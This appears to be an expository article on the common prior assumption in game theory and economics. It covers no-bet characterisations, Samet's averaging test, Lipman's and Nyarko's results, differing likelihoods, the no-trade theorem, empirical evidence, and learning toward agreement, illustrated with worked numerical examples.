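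| | Tom's probability of "bad" is 0.4 | Tom's probability of "bad" is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crate bad | 0 | 22 |
| Crate sound | 20 | 2 |

No common prior fits these beliefs. Vera's beliefs require the two states in each row to be equally likely, and Tom's require the two states in the right-hand column to be equally likely, so all four states would have to be equally likely. But in the left-hand column, Tom thinks "sound" is 1.5 times as likely as "bad". Aumann's theorem can't be used to show this inconsistency, because there is no uncertain event for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge.

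If the crate is bad, Vera expects the ticket to pay the average of 0 and 22 cents, and if it is sound, the average of 20 and 2. Either way she values it at 11 cents. Tom values it at 0.6 × 20 = 12 cents if his probability that the crate is bad is 0.4, and at 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 = 12 cents if that probability is 0.5. So it is common knowledge that Vera values the ticket at 11 cents and Tom at 12, and that both expect to gain if she sells it to him for 11.5 cents.

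Bonanno and Nehring count something as an aspect of belief if, whenever two probability distributions have the same value for it, any mixture of them has that value too. The probability of an event and the expected value of a ticket both qualify. How sure someone is does not qualify, because a person certain that the crate is bad and a person certain that it is sound are equally sure, but someone whose beliefs were an even mixture of theirs would be completely unsure. Leaving this out is sensible, since it can be common knowledge that Tom has looked in the crate and is sure, while Vera has not looked and is unsure, without the two disagreeing about anything.

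With aspects defined in this way, Bonanno and Nehring prove that two people's beliefs are consistent if and only if there is no aspect on which they commonly believe that their values differ. To check for such an aspect, it is enough to look for a bet that they commonly believe they both want to make. The claim that Vera and Tom have a common prior therefore means that no such bet exists, even if they never shared an ex ante stage.

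Bonanno and Nehring acknowledge limits to their answer to Gul. The equivalence holds for a weak kind of consistency, under which the common prior may give probability zero to the actual state. Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium needs a stronger kind, which also requires that nobody has false beliefs and that this is commonly believed. Rationality alone cannot guarantee that, since a rational person can be misinformed. With three or more people, the test is whether there are side payments, adding up to zero, that everyone expects to gain from. Each person is then judging a different ticket, so passing the test no longer shows that they agree about anything. Bonanno and Nehring are unsure whether this version makes sense without implicitly bringing back an ex ante stage.

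Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, also proves that people who cannot agree to disagree have beliefs that could come from a common prior. He states the existence of a common prior using only what people currently know and believe, without a space of states. His proof needs a technical condition, compactness, which every finite model meets. He shows by example that the condition is necessary, since in some infinite models there is neither an acceptable bet nor a common prior. In those models, a shared probability distribution may not work even as a convenient fiction for describing consistent beliefs. Even for finite models with several players, Hellman and Pintér distinguish three notions of a common prior, each matched to its own notion of an acceptable trade, and leave the choice to the modeller.

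### Averaging opinions

Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, found a test of consistency that does not involve bets. The test starts with any quantity, such as one that is 1 if the crate is bad and 0 if it is sound. It takes one person's expectation of that quantity, then another person's expectation of that expectation, and so on, in any order that gives everyone infinitely many turns.

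Try this with Vera and Tom from the very first example, in which both gave a bad crate probability 0.2 and then tested one bulb each. Vera's probability is now 0.5 if her bulb was a dud and one seventh if it worked. Tom does not know which, but his own bulb tells him something about it. If his was a dud, he gives probability 0.25 to hers having been one, so he expects her probability to be

0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1/7,

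or about 0.232. If his worked, he expects it to be about 0.194. Vera's expectation of Tom's expectation is then 0.203 if her bulb was a dud and 0.199 if it worked. Further rounds close in on 0.2, and starting with Tom leads to the same place. The calculation recovers the prior from beliefs that they hold after the tests, without anyone asking what they thought before.

Now suppose that nobody has private information, and that Vera's probability is 0.6 and Tom's is 0.4. Vera's expectation is 0.6. Tom knows this, so his expectation of her expectation is also 0.6, and it stays there however many times they alternate. If we start with Tom's expectation instead, the figure stays at 0.4. The result depends on the order, so there is no common prior.

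Samet proves the general result for finite models in which no one gives the true state probability zero. Every such sequence converges, and its limit is common knowledge. Provided common knowledge does not divide the states into separate groups, a common prior exists if and only if, for every quantity, all the orders lead to the same limit. That limit is then the quantity's expected value under the common prior. Morris (2009), in the lecture slides *Trade and Information*, summarises the result loosely, as if a common prior depended on whether the sequence converges, which it always does, even with 0.6 and 0.4.

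The different orders of averaging must also agree for every quantity. In Gul's example, every order gives 0.45 for the probability that the crate is bad. The inconsistency appears only in the average value of the ticket, which stays at 11 cents if Vera goes first and at 12 if Tom does.

The test works because one can treat a person's posteriors as the probabilities of random jumps between states. From any state, the person jumps to one of the states they cannot tell apart from it, with the probability they give to that state. These jumps form a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present position. A prior for Vera is a distribution over states that her jumps leave unchanged, and a common prior is one that everybody's jumps leave unchanged.

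These results show that a common prior can be meaningful without an ex ante stage, but they give less support to Harsanyi's doctrine. If Vera and Tom had once been in the same position with the same reasons, that would help explain why all the averages settle on one number. Without that stage, a defender of the doctrine still has to explain why two rational people's expectations about each other's expectations should converge to the same number, regardless of whose expectation comes first.

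### Whether a common prior can explain anything

Morris's slides present Feinberg's theorem first as good news and then as bad news. Economists use common priors to explain why people with different information do not bet against each other. They rely on the no-trade theorem, by which people with a common prior cannot commonly know that they all want to trade on their information alone. But according to Feinberg, people have a common prior exactly when they cannot commonly know that they want to trade. The explanation is therefore circular, because assuming a common prior amounts to assuming that people cannot commonly know that they want to bet.

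An explanation that relies on an equivalence need not be circular. A triangle has two equal sides if and only if it has two equal angles, and a carpenter who has measured the sides can still explain why the angles match, because the measurement does not depend on the angles. An economist could likewise use a common prior to explain why two people do not bet if they had agreed at a real ex ante stage, or if they had both seen a thousand crates. Morris's point damages the reply to Gul that defines a common prior entirely through present beliefs. That definition gives the assumption a clear meaning, but those who adopt it can no longer offer the assumption as the reason people do not bet.

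An economist also can't conclude that people have a common prior from seeing that they don't bet. The definition covers every conceivable bet, including odd ones like the ticket, whose payment depends on what Tom thinks as well as on the crate. Morris (in the 2020 paper) considers an outsider without private information who offers bets to each of the others. If the payments can depend only on the state and the bettor's own type, and not on what the other bettors believe, the absence of acceptable bets implies only that each person's beliefs, taken separately, fit the outsider's, and not that everyone's beliefs fit together.

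### How much a common prior asks of beliefs

Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows that nearly all the restrictions a common prior places on people's beliefs about one another's beliefs disappear if we consider only finitely many levels of those beliefs. Suppose Vera and Tom have no private information, and it is common knowledge that Vera's probability for a bad crate is 2/3 and Tom's is 1/3. No common prior allows this, but Lipman shows how to build a model with a common prior that matches these beliefs up to any chosen finite level.

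Eight cards are enough for two levels. Cards B1 to B4 mean the crate is bad, and cards S1 to S4 mean it is sound. Someone draws one card, and Vera and Tom both give each card a probability of 1/8. Vera learns only which of the groups {B1, B2, S1}, {B3, B4, S2} and {S3, S4} contains the drawn card. Tom learns only which of {B1, S1, S2}, {B2, S3, S4} and {B3, B4} contains it.

Suppose that the card is B1. Vera's probability for a bad crate is 2/3 and Tom's is 1/3. Vera thinks the card may be B1, B2 or S1, and in all three cases Tom's probability would be 1/3, so she is certain of it. Tom is likewise certain that hers is 2/3. If asked about the crate and about each other's opinion of it, they would give the same answers as two people with different priors and no private information. The two situations differ at the next level, because Vera is not certain that Tom is certain that her probability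 is 2/3. For all she knows, the card is B2. Tom would then think it might be S3, and if it were S3, Vera would be certain that the crate was sound. With sixteen cards, the two situations would match for one more level.

Lipman proves that this is possible for any finite number of levels and any finite model in which the priors have the same support, meaning that everyone gives positive probability to the same states. The only thing a common prior rules out at finite levels is a difference in support. For example, one person cannot be sure both that the crate is bad and that the other person gives this probability zero. (In infinite models Lipman needs a further condition on how fast the probabilities shrink.)

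This gives good protection against counterexamples to Harsanyi's view that rational beliefs should be consistent. Two careful people may openly hold 2/3 and 1/3, each knowing the other's figure, without this showing that they lack a common prior. But this protection doesn't support the doctrine, because it would be just as available if the doctrine were false. The private information it attributes to people may also be as contrived as the groups of cards. Nor does it follow that beliefs are always close enough to consistent for practical purposes. Lipman shows that belief hierarchies consistent with a common prior lie arbitrarily near every other hierarchy on a standard measure, but he warns that people whose hierarchies are nearly identical on this measure can behave very differently. For example, Vera and Tom can commonly know that a bet suits them both when 2/3 and 1/3 are common knowledge,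 but not in the models with cards, however many cards there are.

A result by the economist Yaw Nyarko seems to point the other way. In *Most games violate the common priors doctrine* (2010), he proves that among all the beliefs that players' types could have about each other, the consistent ones have Lebesgue measure zero. Roughly, beliefs chosen at random from the whole range would have zero probability of being consistent.

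The two sellers whose beliefs fitted no common prior show why. Each has high or low costs, so their beliefs about each other consist of four probabilities, one for each type. Suppose three of these stay as they were, and only the probability that the second seller, when his own costs are low, assigns to the first having low costs can change. A common prior then exists only if that probability is exactly 81/82. Because the other three numbers fix the fourth, the consistent combinations form a three-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional space of all combinations. *From posteriors to priors via cycles* (Rodrigues-Neto) gives general conditions for checking whether a set of posteriors could have come from a common prior.

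Beliefs consistent with a common prior form a set whose dimension, relative to that of the space of all possible beliefs, tends to zero as the number of people grows. With ten sellers, each with high or low costs, there are twenty types. Each type needs 511 numbers to describe its beliefs about the other nine sellers, so the twenty types need 10,220 in all. A common prior over the 1,024 combinations of costs takes only 1,023 numbers to describe.

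This is consistent with Lipman's result, which concerns the much larger space of all belief hierarchies. Even within one space, a set can come arbitrarily close to every point and still have measure zero, as the fractions do among the numbers between 0 and 1.

Consistent beliefs may be common in practice even though they have measure zero, because nobody chooses beliefs at random. Two people who read the same clock will give the same time, although two randomly chosen times have probability zero of agreeing exactly. But Nyarko's theorem makes it unreasonable to treat consistency as the default and explain only departures from it. Someone who expects consistency has to identify a common cause, like the clock, that would produce it. Among ten sellers, that cause would have to bring thousands of separate probabilities into line, most of them about combinations of rivals that no seller has ever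 met.

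## People who read the same evidence differently

Shared evidence is an obvious candidate for a common cause that could bring so many probabilities into line. Aumann relies on it when he denies that people who have always had the same information could rationally hold different probabilities. But what someone learns from a signal depends on their prior as well as on the signal. A prior over states and signals always splits into two factors:

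p(state, signal) = p(state) × p(signal | state).

The first factor is the probability of each state before any evidence, and the second is the set of likelihoods. With two states, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of their likelihoods. For Vera's dud bulb the ratio was 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, which raised her odds on a bad crate from 1:4 to 1:1.

Suppose Tom also starts at 0.2 and sees the same dud, but thinks that two in ten bulbs in a sound crate are duds. His likelihood ratio is 2, so his odds go to 1 to 2 and his probability to one third. With other likelihoods, he could have ended anywhere between 0 and 1. Two people who start with the same prior and see the same evidence can therefore reach different beliefs unless they also share the likelihood ratio.

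### Alice and Bob

In his lecture slides, Morris has an example in which people agree completely about the first factor. There are two states, L and H, and Alice and Bob both give each a probability of 1/2. A signal, l or h, indicates the state but is sometimes wrong. Alice thinks it is right with probability 3/4, and Bob thinks 2/3. Their priors are:

| State and signal | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
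| L, l | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| L, h | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| H, l | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| H, h | 3/8 | 1/3 |

If both see the signal l, Alice's probability for L becomes 3/4 and Bob's becomes 2/3. Neither has evidence that the other lacks, and they can go on disagreeing openly.

In Morris's version only Alice sees the signal, and she and Bob make a bet. Alice predicts the state. If she is right, Bob pays her $24, and if she is wrong, she pays him $60. Alice expects to gain

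3/4 × 24 − 1/4 × 60 = 3 dollars,

and Bob expects to gain

1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 24 = 4 dollars.

(The slides misprint Bob's gain as 2.) Both figures are the same whichever signal arrives, so Alice wants the bet both before and after she sees the signal. She also has no reason to cheat, because predicting the state she thinks less likely would cost her $39 on average.

Morris uses the example to explain overconfidence, which researchers in finance define as overestimating the precision of one's own information. Alice is overconfident only relative to Bob. If the signal is right three times in four, Bob has misjudged it.

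Suppose the two accuracies are reversed, so that Alice thinks the signal is right with probability 2/3 and Bob thinks 3/4. The payments are reversed too, so Alice pays Bob 24 when her prediction is right and receives 60 when it is wrong. If she predicts honestly, she expects to gain 4 and Bob expects to gain 3. But she can expect to gain 32 by predicting the state she thinks less likely, and Bob, who can work this out, will refuse to bet. So a difference in readings doesn't always lead to a bet when only one person sees the evidence. If both could see the signal, they could bet directly on whether it matched the state, and a difference in either direction would be enough for them to do so.

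### Where the argument for a common prior fails

Without the signal, Alice and Bob agree about the states, and nothing has influenced one of them but not the other. They then see the same signal and end up at 3/4 and 2/3, even though the argument of tracing beliefs back implies that their later beliefs can differ only if their information does.

The argument goes wrong in moving from equal information to equal beliefs. A person can get from a signal to a posterior only by Bayes' rule, which requires likelihoods. The conclusion that equal information produces equal posteriors therefore assumes equal likelihoods, which are part of the common prior that the argument was supposed to establish.

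Differences in how people read a signal often come from earlier experience. Perhaps Alice has mostly seen signals of this kind be right, and Bob has mostly seen them be wrong. A defender of the doctrine can then say that their different likelihoods reflect different information, which they can pool. But they can also disagree when they have seen the same record. Suppose that 60 of 90 past signals were right, including 30 of the last 40. Bob counts all 90 and estimates the source's accuracy at 2/3. Alice thinks the source improved after the fiftieth signal, so she counts only the last 40 and estimates 3/4. They could look for evidence about whether sources of this kind tend to improve, but they would have to interpret that evidence too.

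The regress ends at the primitive prior. If E is one long signal containing everything a person has ever observed, their probability for a state is proportional to p(state) × p(E | state). The likelihood p(E | state) cannot come from experience, because E already contains all of the person's experience. Earlier experience can therefore explain why Alice and Bob read today's signal differently, but it cannot show that they would agree if they had the same experience. Enough shared experience may bring their readings of the next signal close together, but that would support only a common stage-game prior.

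Describing the state more fully only moves the disagreement from the likelihoods to the prior. If the state includes the signal's accuracy, Alice and Bob agree on every likelihood, since nobody disputes that a signal with an accuracy of 3/4 is right three times in four. But they then disagree about the probability of each accuracy.

The defender needs the uniqueness thesis to hold for likelihoods. This is plausible in some cases. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* observes that when a situation has a natural likelihood function, modellers usually assume that everyone's prior agrees with it. Someone who knows that four in ten bulbs are duds and that the draw is random can hardly give drawing a dud any probability other than 0.4. It is much less clear what the natural likelihood would be for a change of tone in a company's annual report.

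Hanson's argument about the origins of priors avoids this circularity because it doesn't start from equal information. But it rules out different readings only if Alice and Bob agree about how they came to have those readings, and their evidence about that can also be read in more than one way.

### Concordant beliefs and the no-trade theorem

Economists often need only the second factor to be common. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, call beliefs *concordant* when, for every state θ and signal x,

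p_1(x | θ) = p_2(x | θ) = … = p_n(x | θ).

Vera and Tom gave the first crate different probabilities of being bad, 0.5 and 0.1, but their beliefs were concordant because they agreed on how common duds were in each kind of crate. Alice and Bob agree about the states but are not concordant. Milgrom and Stokey point out that concordant beliefs arise naturally in statistical problems, where people may disagree about an unknown quantity but the distribution of the data given that quantity is objective.

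Their no-trade theorem covers cases like a grain trader who receives a private crop report halfway through the season and wonders whether to speculate on it. Its main conditions are that no trader likes risk, that the traders have already made every mutually beneficial trade that depends only on the state before any signals arrive, and that their beliefs are concordant. It does not require a common prior. Under these conditions, if it becomes common knowledge that a further trade that depends only on the state is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, everyone must be indifferent between making it and not. If all the traders strictly dislike risk, there is no further trade at all.

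The proof shows why concordance is enough:

1. Suppose it were common knowledge that everyone was willing to make some trade, and that at least one person strictly preferred it. Let R be the set of states of the world produced by the test for common knowledge.
2. Nobody expects to lose by the trade in any cell of their partition inside R. So before the signals arrived, everyone would have accepted the agreement "make this trade if R occurs, and otherwise do nothing", and someone would have strictly preferred it.
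3. Payments under this agreement may depend on the signals as well as on the state. For each state, replace them with their average over the signals. People who don't like risk will find the averaged payments at least as good.
4. Since the likelihoods are common, everyone uses the same weights to work out the averages, so the averaged payments still balance, with one person's receipts matching the others' payments.
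5. So before the signals there was a trade depending only on the state that would have made someone better off and nobody worse off. This contradicts the condition that the traders had already made all such trades.

Step 4 fails for Alice and Bob's bet. In each state, Alice's average receipt is +3 under her likelihoods and Bob's is +4 under his, but the two sides of a single bet cannot both have positive averages under the same likelihoods.

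Suppose that Vera and Tom, starting from priors of 0.5 and 0.1, have bet on the crate until both are just willing to swap a dollar payable if it is bad (a "bad" dollar) for a dollar payable if it is sound (a "sound" dollar). They then find a dud. If both read it with a likelihood ratio of 4, both now value a "bad" dollar at four "sound" dollars, and they have no reason to trade. If Tom's ratio is only 2, he will sell a "bad" dollar for anything above two "sound" dollars, and Vera will pay up to four, so they can trade at three. Milgrom and Stokey prove that, under mild conditions on utilities, a public announcement leaves no reason for further trade exactly when everyone has the same likelihood ratios. Disagreement about the states therefore leads people to trade once, but they have a reason to trade again after news only if they read it differently.

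When the evidence is private, the theorem also depends on people learning from each other's willingness to trade. In an example of Milgrom and Stokey's, two people consider a one-dollar bet on whether the state is A or B. They share this prior:

| Signal | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The first person wins the bet if the state is A, and learns only whether the signal is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. The second wins if it is B, and learns only whether the signal is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. If the signal is 3, each thinks they have a two-thirds chance of winning, so both are tempted to bet. But the second person would refuse after signal 1. If the first person saw {1, 2} and found the second willing, the signal must be 2, which favours B, so the first should refuse after {1, 2}. By the same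 reasoning, the second should refuse after {4, 5}. Each can now infer from the other's willingness that the signal is 3, and at 3 the bet is even. They can infer this because they share the table. Alice learns nothing new from Bob's willingness to bet, because he would be willing whatever she had seen.

### Leaving out different things

People can also read evidence differently while agreeing about every frequency they consider. Mailath and Samuelson (2020), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, describe a state as a long list of variables drawn from a single distribution. Nobody can track the whole list, so each person picks out some of the variables, which make up that person's *model*. Each person then learns from an unlimited record of past cases how often the event of interest occurred for each combination of those variables' values. To predict a share price, for example, a "fundamentalist"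 looks at factors such as the firm's debts and profit margins, while a "chartist" looks at price trends and trading volumes.

Suppose two variables are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally likely, and the event occurs only when both are 1. One person's model includes both variables, and the other's includes only the first. Before any evidence, both give the event a probability of 1/4. They are then told that the second variable is 1. The first person moves to 1/2. The second person stays at 1/4, because the second variable is not in this person's model and gives no information about the first. The two people again differ in their likelihoods. The second variable is always 1 when the event occurs and is 1 in a third of the other cases, so the correct likelihood ratio is 3, but the second person treats it as 1.

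Sharing opinions may not help. Mailath and Samuelson let people announce their probabilities, revise them after hearing the others', and announce them again. In one example there are again two independent variables, and each of two people observes a different one and thinks only that one relevant. When both variables are 0, the first person's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 9/16, and neither learns anything they consider relevant from the other's figure. Together they have all the information, but the true probability given both variables is 7/8, which is higher than any average of their opinions.

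One objection is that people with an unlimited record should notice that they have left something out. In the first example, someone who checked the second variable would soon see that the event never occurs when it is 0. Mailath and Samuelson reply that they assume an unlimited record only to separate the effects of incomplete models from the problems of small samples. They add that real data are finite, that there is no limit to the variables one could collect, and that infinitely many models will fit any given data perfectly. This reply is convincing for share prices but not for cases with a few variables that anyone can check. They acknowledge that their agents' refusal to change models is an assumption.

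They do find that people's beliefs come close together when their models have a large enough part in common, even if each model also contains some very strange elements and the information is widely scattered. On this account, agreement depends more on a shared understanding of evidence than on having the same evidence, whereas Harsanyi's doctrine emphasizes having the same evidence.

### The same words with different meanings

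Halpern and Kets (2014), in *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors*, study people who have a common prior but use words differently. A car's colour has a wavelength of 400, 403 or 405 nanometres, and two players think these equally likely. The first player calls the colour burgundy at 400 and 403, and the second at 403 and 405. The wavelength is actually 403, so both see a burgundy car. The first player is then certain that the wavelength is between 399 and 404, while the second gives this a probability of 1/2.

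Halpern and Kets conclude that the usual defence of common priors, which they trace to Harsanyi and Aumann, is not valid. A defender can object that the players have different information, because one learns "400 or 403" from the word "burgundy" and the other learns "403 or 405". If they told each other this, both would conclude that the figure was 403. The objection seems right about the car, and it shows that much depends on whether "the same information" means the same words or the same facts.

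Their second version is harder to dismiss. A central bank will publicly announce either that the economy is "burgeoning" or that it is not, and both players believe it tells the truth. They agree in advance about the probabilities of three economic conditions, but the first thinks the bank would use the word in the first two conditions, and the second thinks it would do so in the last two. After hearing "burgeoning", the first player gives a probability of 1/2 to each of the first two conditions, and the second gives 1/2 to each of the last two. Neither has private information, and they can openly disagree and bet. They have a common prior over the economic conditions but not over the conditions and announcements together, because they disagree about how likely the announcement is in the first and last conditions.

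The disagreement here comes from ambiguity, whereas some differences in priors have no identifiable source. Halpern and Kets take up a demand by Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, that economists should appeal to unexplained differences in priors only when they "can imagine an origin for the differences in beliefs". Ambiguity is one such origin, but it cannot explain every difference. Suppose one player knows whether a statement is true, and two others, who know that this player knows, give it probabilities of 2/3 and 3/4. Halpern and Kets show that no ambiguity about the statement could produce these beliefs from a common prior.

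### Evidence from markets and experiments

Companies announce their earnings to everyone at once, so share trading after an announcement can be used to test whether investors interpret public news in the same way. Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, studied trading volumes and share returns around public announcements and argued that the pattern is inconsistent with the usual assumption that everyone interprets the news identically. The cases that count against this assumption are those with heavy trading but little change in price. If everyone interprets the news identically and the price hardly moves, the news was probably unimportant, and few people should have had a reason to trade on it.

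They also tested the standard model of belief revision on analysts' forecasts, and the assumption that everyone interprets news identically did not fit those either. In the standard model, a new forecast is a weighted average of the old one and the value the news indicates. If one analyst forecasts earnings of $1.00 a share and another $1.20, and after the same announcement the first lowers the forecast and the second raises it, then the first must have taken the news to indicate less than $1.00 and the second more than $1.20.

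In *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, Bamber, Barron and Stober measured differences in interpretation using analysts' revised forecasts of annual earnings after quarterly earnings announcements. Their results support Kandel and Pearson's explanation of trading that accompanies small price changes. Morris cites the large volume of trade in financial markets as a reason to relax the common prior assumption in models of those markets.

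Market data cannot rule out private information, however. A rise in a firm's stock of unsold goods is bad news to someone who knows that orders are falling and good news to someone who knows that a large order is due next month. These two people could have a common prior and still respond to the same announcement in opposite ways. Mailath and Samuelson cite a study by Giacomini, Skreta and Turén (2020) that followed individuals over a longer period. In it, 75 professional forecasters predicted US inflation for each year from 2007 to 2014 and could revise each prediction until that year ended. The forecasters seem to have updated roughly as Bayesians, more so outside the crisis years, but with different models. They kept those models and continued to disagree.

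Zimper (2007), in *Half empty, half full and the possibility of agreeing to disagree*, cites an experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed people two supposed statistical studies, one supporting the claim that capital punishment deters crime and the other rejecting it. Everyone saw the same two studies, yet their opinions moved further apart. If the only question is whether capital punishment deters crime, people who share the same likelihoods and update by Bayes' rule multiply their odds by the same ratio, so they cannot move in opposite directions. Either the participants read the studies differently or some of them did not update by Bayes' rule.

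This distinction matters because the doctrine applies only to rational people. Zimper takes the second view and models people who update with an optimistic or pessimistic bias, so they can reach different beliefs from the same prior and the same data. These people violate one of Savage's axioms, so a defender of the doctrine can set them aside. But the first explanation is also possible, because someone who already has good grounds for believing in deterrence may reasonably suspect that a study finding none was badly done.

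More recent experiments also separate the information people receive from how they interpret it. In *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*, Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025) gave participants in two experiments identical information about the likely outcome of the 2024 US presidential election. Researchers usually attribute differences in how people respond to such information to partisan bias, but Bronnikov and colleagues found that surprise also matters. Responding to surprise can be rational. A viewer who expects a television channel to predict victory for its favourite regardless will learn little when it does so, and much more when it predicts defeat.

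Aina and Schneider (2025), in *Weighting Competing Models*, gave people data that several different processes could have produced. Most commonly, people updated by putting full weight on the process that fitted the data best. Some participants gave weight to more than one process, as Bayes' rule requires, but often in a biased way. These biases frequently made people more confident in a particular state whatever the data were, which is impossible for a Bayesian.

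In a made-up example, Vera and Tom both think a crate is equally likely to be bad or sound, and they test it with a gauge that is equally likely to be wired either of two ways. With the first wiring, it turns red for nine bad crates in ten. With the second, it turns red for one bad crate in ten. It turns red for half of sound crates with either wiring, and otherwise it turns green. Vera averages over the two wirings, so neither colour tells her anything about the crate and she stays at 0.5. Tom assumes the wiring that best fits the colour he sees, which is the first if the gauge turns red and the second if it turns green. In both cases, his probability that the crate is bad rises to 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. They therefore disagree after seeing the same colour, even though they agreed beforehand about the crate and how the gauge might work.

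*Real and Assumed Information* (2025) likewise links disagreement among people with the same information to a failure to consider uncertainty about which model is correct. Ignoring this uncertainty also makes them too sure of their conclusions.

People may not notice how differently others read the evidence. In Evdokimov and Garfagnini's (2023) *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning*, participants updated their beliefs on a series of public signals and estimated how far they disagreed with others. The average participant underestimated the disagreement. Participants with higher cognitive ability perceived less of it, and learning more about the state did little to change perceived disagreement. This is awkward for Aumann's view that priors are common knowledge. Alice and Bob each know how the other reads the signal, so they can see that their disagreement comes from their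 likelihoods. If Bob wrongly assumed that Alice read it as he does, he would have to attribute her different conclusion to private information that she does not have.

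## How sampling the same process brings beliefs together

Alice and Bob disagreed about how often a signal is right, but they could settle this by comparing signals with what turned out to be true. After enough comparisons, they should arrive at nearly the same figure, whatever each believed at first. A model of the next signal can then use that figure for both of them as part of a common stage-game prior. This argument avoids the difficulties of Harsanyi's doctrine because it doesn't depend on what a rational person would believe without evidence.

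### A hundred checked signals

Suppose Alice and Bob are unsure of the signal's accuracy and spread their probabilities over all values from 0 to 1. A Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to describe such beliefs, and its mean is a / (a + b). After k right signals and m wrong ones, Bayes' rule turns it into Beta(a + k, b + m), so a and b act like counts of right and wrong signals already seen. Alice starts with Beta(3, 1) and Bob with Beta(2, 1). Their probabilities that the next signal will be right are the means, 0.750 and 0.667, as in their original example.

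They then follow 100 cases together, finding out the state after each signal, and 70 of the signals are right. Alice now has Beta(73, 31) and Bob has Beta(72, 31), so their forecasts for the next signal are

73/104 = 0.702 and 72/103 = 0.699.

The gap has shrunk from 0.083 to 0.003. After n cases with k right, it is

(n − k + 1) / ((n + 3)(n + 4)),

which is always less than 1/(n + 4). No record of 100 cases, however strange, could leave them more than a hundredth apart.

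Their old bet no longer attracts Alice. She stood to win $24 if she predicted the state correctly and lose $60 if she did not, so the bet is worth taking only if the signal is right more than 60/84, or 0.714, of the time. Alice's estimate used to be above that figure and Bob's below it, but now both are below. Their forecasts still differ slightly, so they could find another bet. If Bob sold Alice a ticket for 70 cents that paid a dollar if the next signal was right, she would expect to gain about 0.2 cents and he about 0.1. Even a tiny cost of arranging the bet would outweigh those gains.

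Alice's and Bob's primitive priors still differ, as Vera's and Tom's did after their thousand crates, but the difference no longer matters for this source. For a new, unrelated source, Alice and Bob might start again from Beta(3, 1) and Beta(2, 1).

### The same draws or separate ones

Alice and Bob watched the same 100 cases, but people who "share experience" often see different cases. For example, two doctors see different patients with the same disease, and two traders remember different deals in the same market.

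Suppose Alice checks 100 signals and finds 74 right, while Bob checks a different 100 from the same source and finds 66 right. Their forecasts are 77/104 = 0.740 and 68/103 = 0.660, so they are about as far apart as when they started. This is not unusual, because if the true accuracy is 0.7, the difference between two separate samples of 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.065. The typical gap shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases would reduce it to a tenth, compared with about a hundredth if both people saw the same cases.

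With separate draws, though, most of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in information, as Harsanyi thought all rational disagreement should. If Alice and Bob pooled their records, they would have 140 right out of 200, and forecasts of 0.701 and 0.700. A modeller can therefore still use a common prior, but should treat the two records as private signals and not assume that Alice and Bob hold the same forecast. They also don't know each other's forecasts exactly, which matters if they have to act together.

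### Seeing signals but never the states

Now suppose that Alice and Bob see 100 signals and never find out the states. If the accuracy is r, the probability of the signal l in any one case is

P(l) = 1/2 × r + 1/2 × (1 − r) = 1/2.

Every sequence of 100 signals has probability (1/2)^100 whatever the accuracy, so no sequence is evidence for one accuracy over another. Alice's belief about the accuracy stays at Beta(3, 1) and Bob's at Beta(2, 1), and a million more signals would not change either. But they agree completely about the signals, since both expect half of them to be l.

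The cancellation depends on the states being equally likely. If the state were L in 80% of cases and both knew this, l would occur with frequency 0.2 + 0.6r, and they could work out the accuracy r from the signals alone. A long-run frequency of 0.62 would mean an accuracy of 0.7. But they would first need to agree on the 80%.

So people can predict what they observe without learning what lies behind it. They can also learn what lies behind it and still be unable to predict what they will observe. *Rational Expectations and Rational Learning* (Blume and Easley 1993) describes a number x that starts between 0 and 1. In each round, x becomes 2x if it is at most 1/2 and 2 − 2x if it is more, and an observer finds out which half of the interval x was in. After T rounds the observer knows the starting point to within 2^−T, yet the probability that the next number will be in the lower half tends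 to 1/2, because each step doubles the remaining uncertainty. Two observers with different beliefs about the starting point would come to agree on both the starting point and the forecast, but they would forecast no better than someone tossing a coin.

### Savage's claim

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, attribute a strong version of the learning argument to Savage's 1954 book. A Bayesian who gives the truth positive probability will eventually learn it if the signals are informative about it. Two such people who see the same signals will therefore eventually agree, even if they start far apart.

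The crates show why this works when there are only a few possibilities. Vera thinks it 0.5 likely that a particular crate is bad, and Tom thinks it 0.1 likely. They test bulbs from it together, putting each one back. Every dud multiplies the odds on a bad crate by 4, and every working bulb multiplies them by 2/3. In a crate that really is bad, 30 tests will typically produce about 12 duds, which multiplies both people's odds by

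4^12 × (2/3)^18, or about 11,000.

Vera's probability becomes 0.9999 and Tom's 0.9992. The multiplier is the same for both only because they agree on the likelihoods. It grows without limit, so it outweighs any difference in their starting odds, but if Tom had started at zero, he would have stayed there.

The claim also assumes that both people think of the tests as repeated draws from one process. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, expresses this assumption in terms of personal probabilities. He calls a sequence symmetric if the person's probability for any pattern of successes and failures depends only on how many there are of each. Bruno de Finetti had proved that anyone with such beliefs behaves exactly as if there were an unknown success rate p, with a probability distribution M over its possible values. For Alice, M is Beta(3, 1). De Finetti's result applies to her even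 if there is no true accuracy to discover, as long as she thinks the order of the tests is irrelevant.

Savage adds that such a person is very sure a long run of observations will bring them close to certainty about p. But if M gives probability zero to some range of values, "no amount of evidence can alter that opinion". He also proves that a person treats past cases as irrelevant to future ones precisely when M puts all its probability on a single value.

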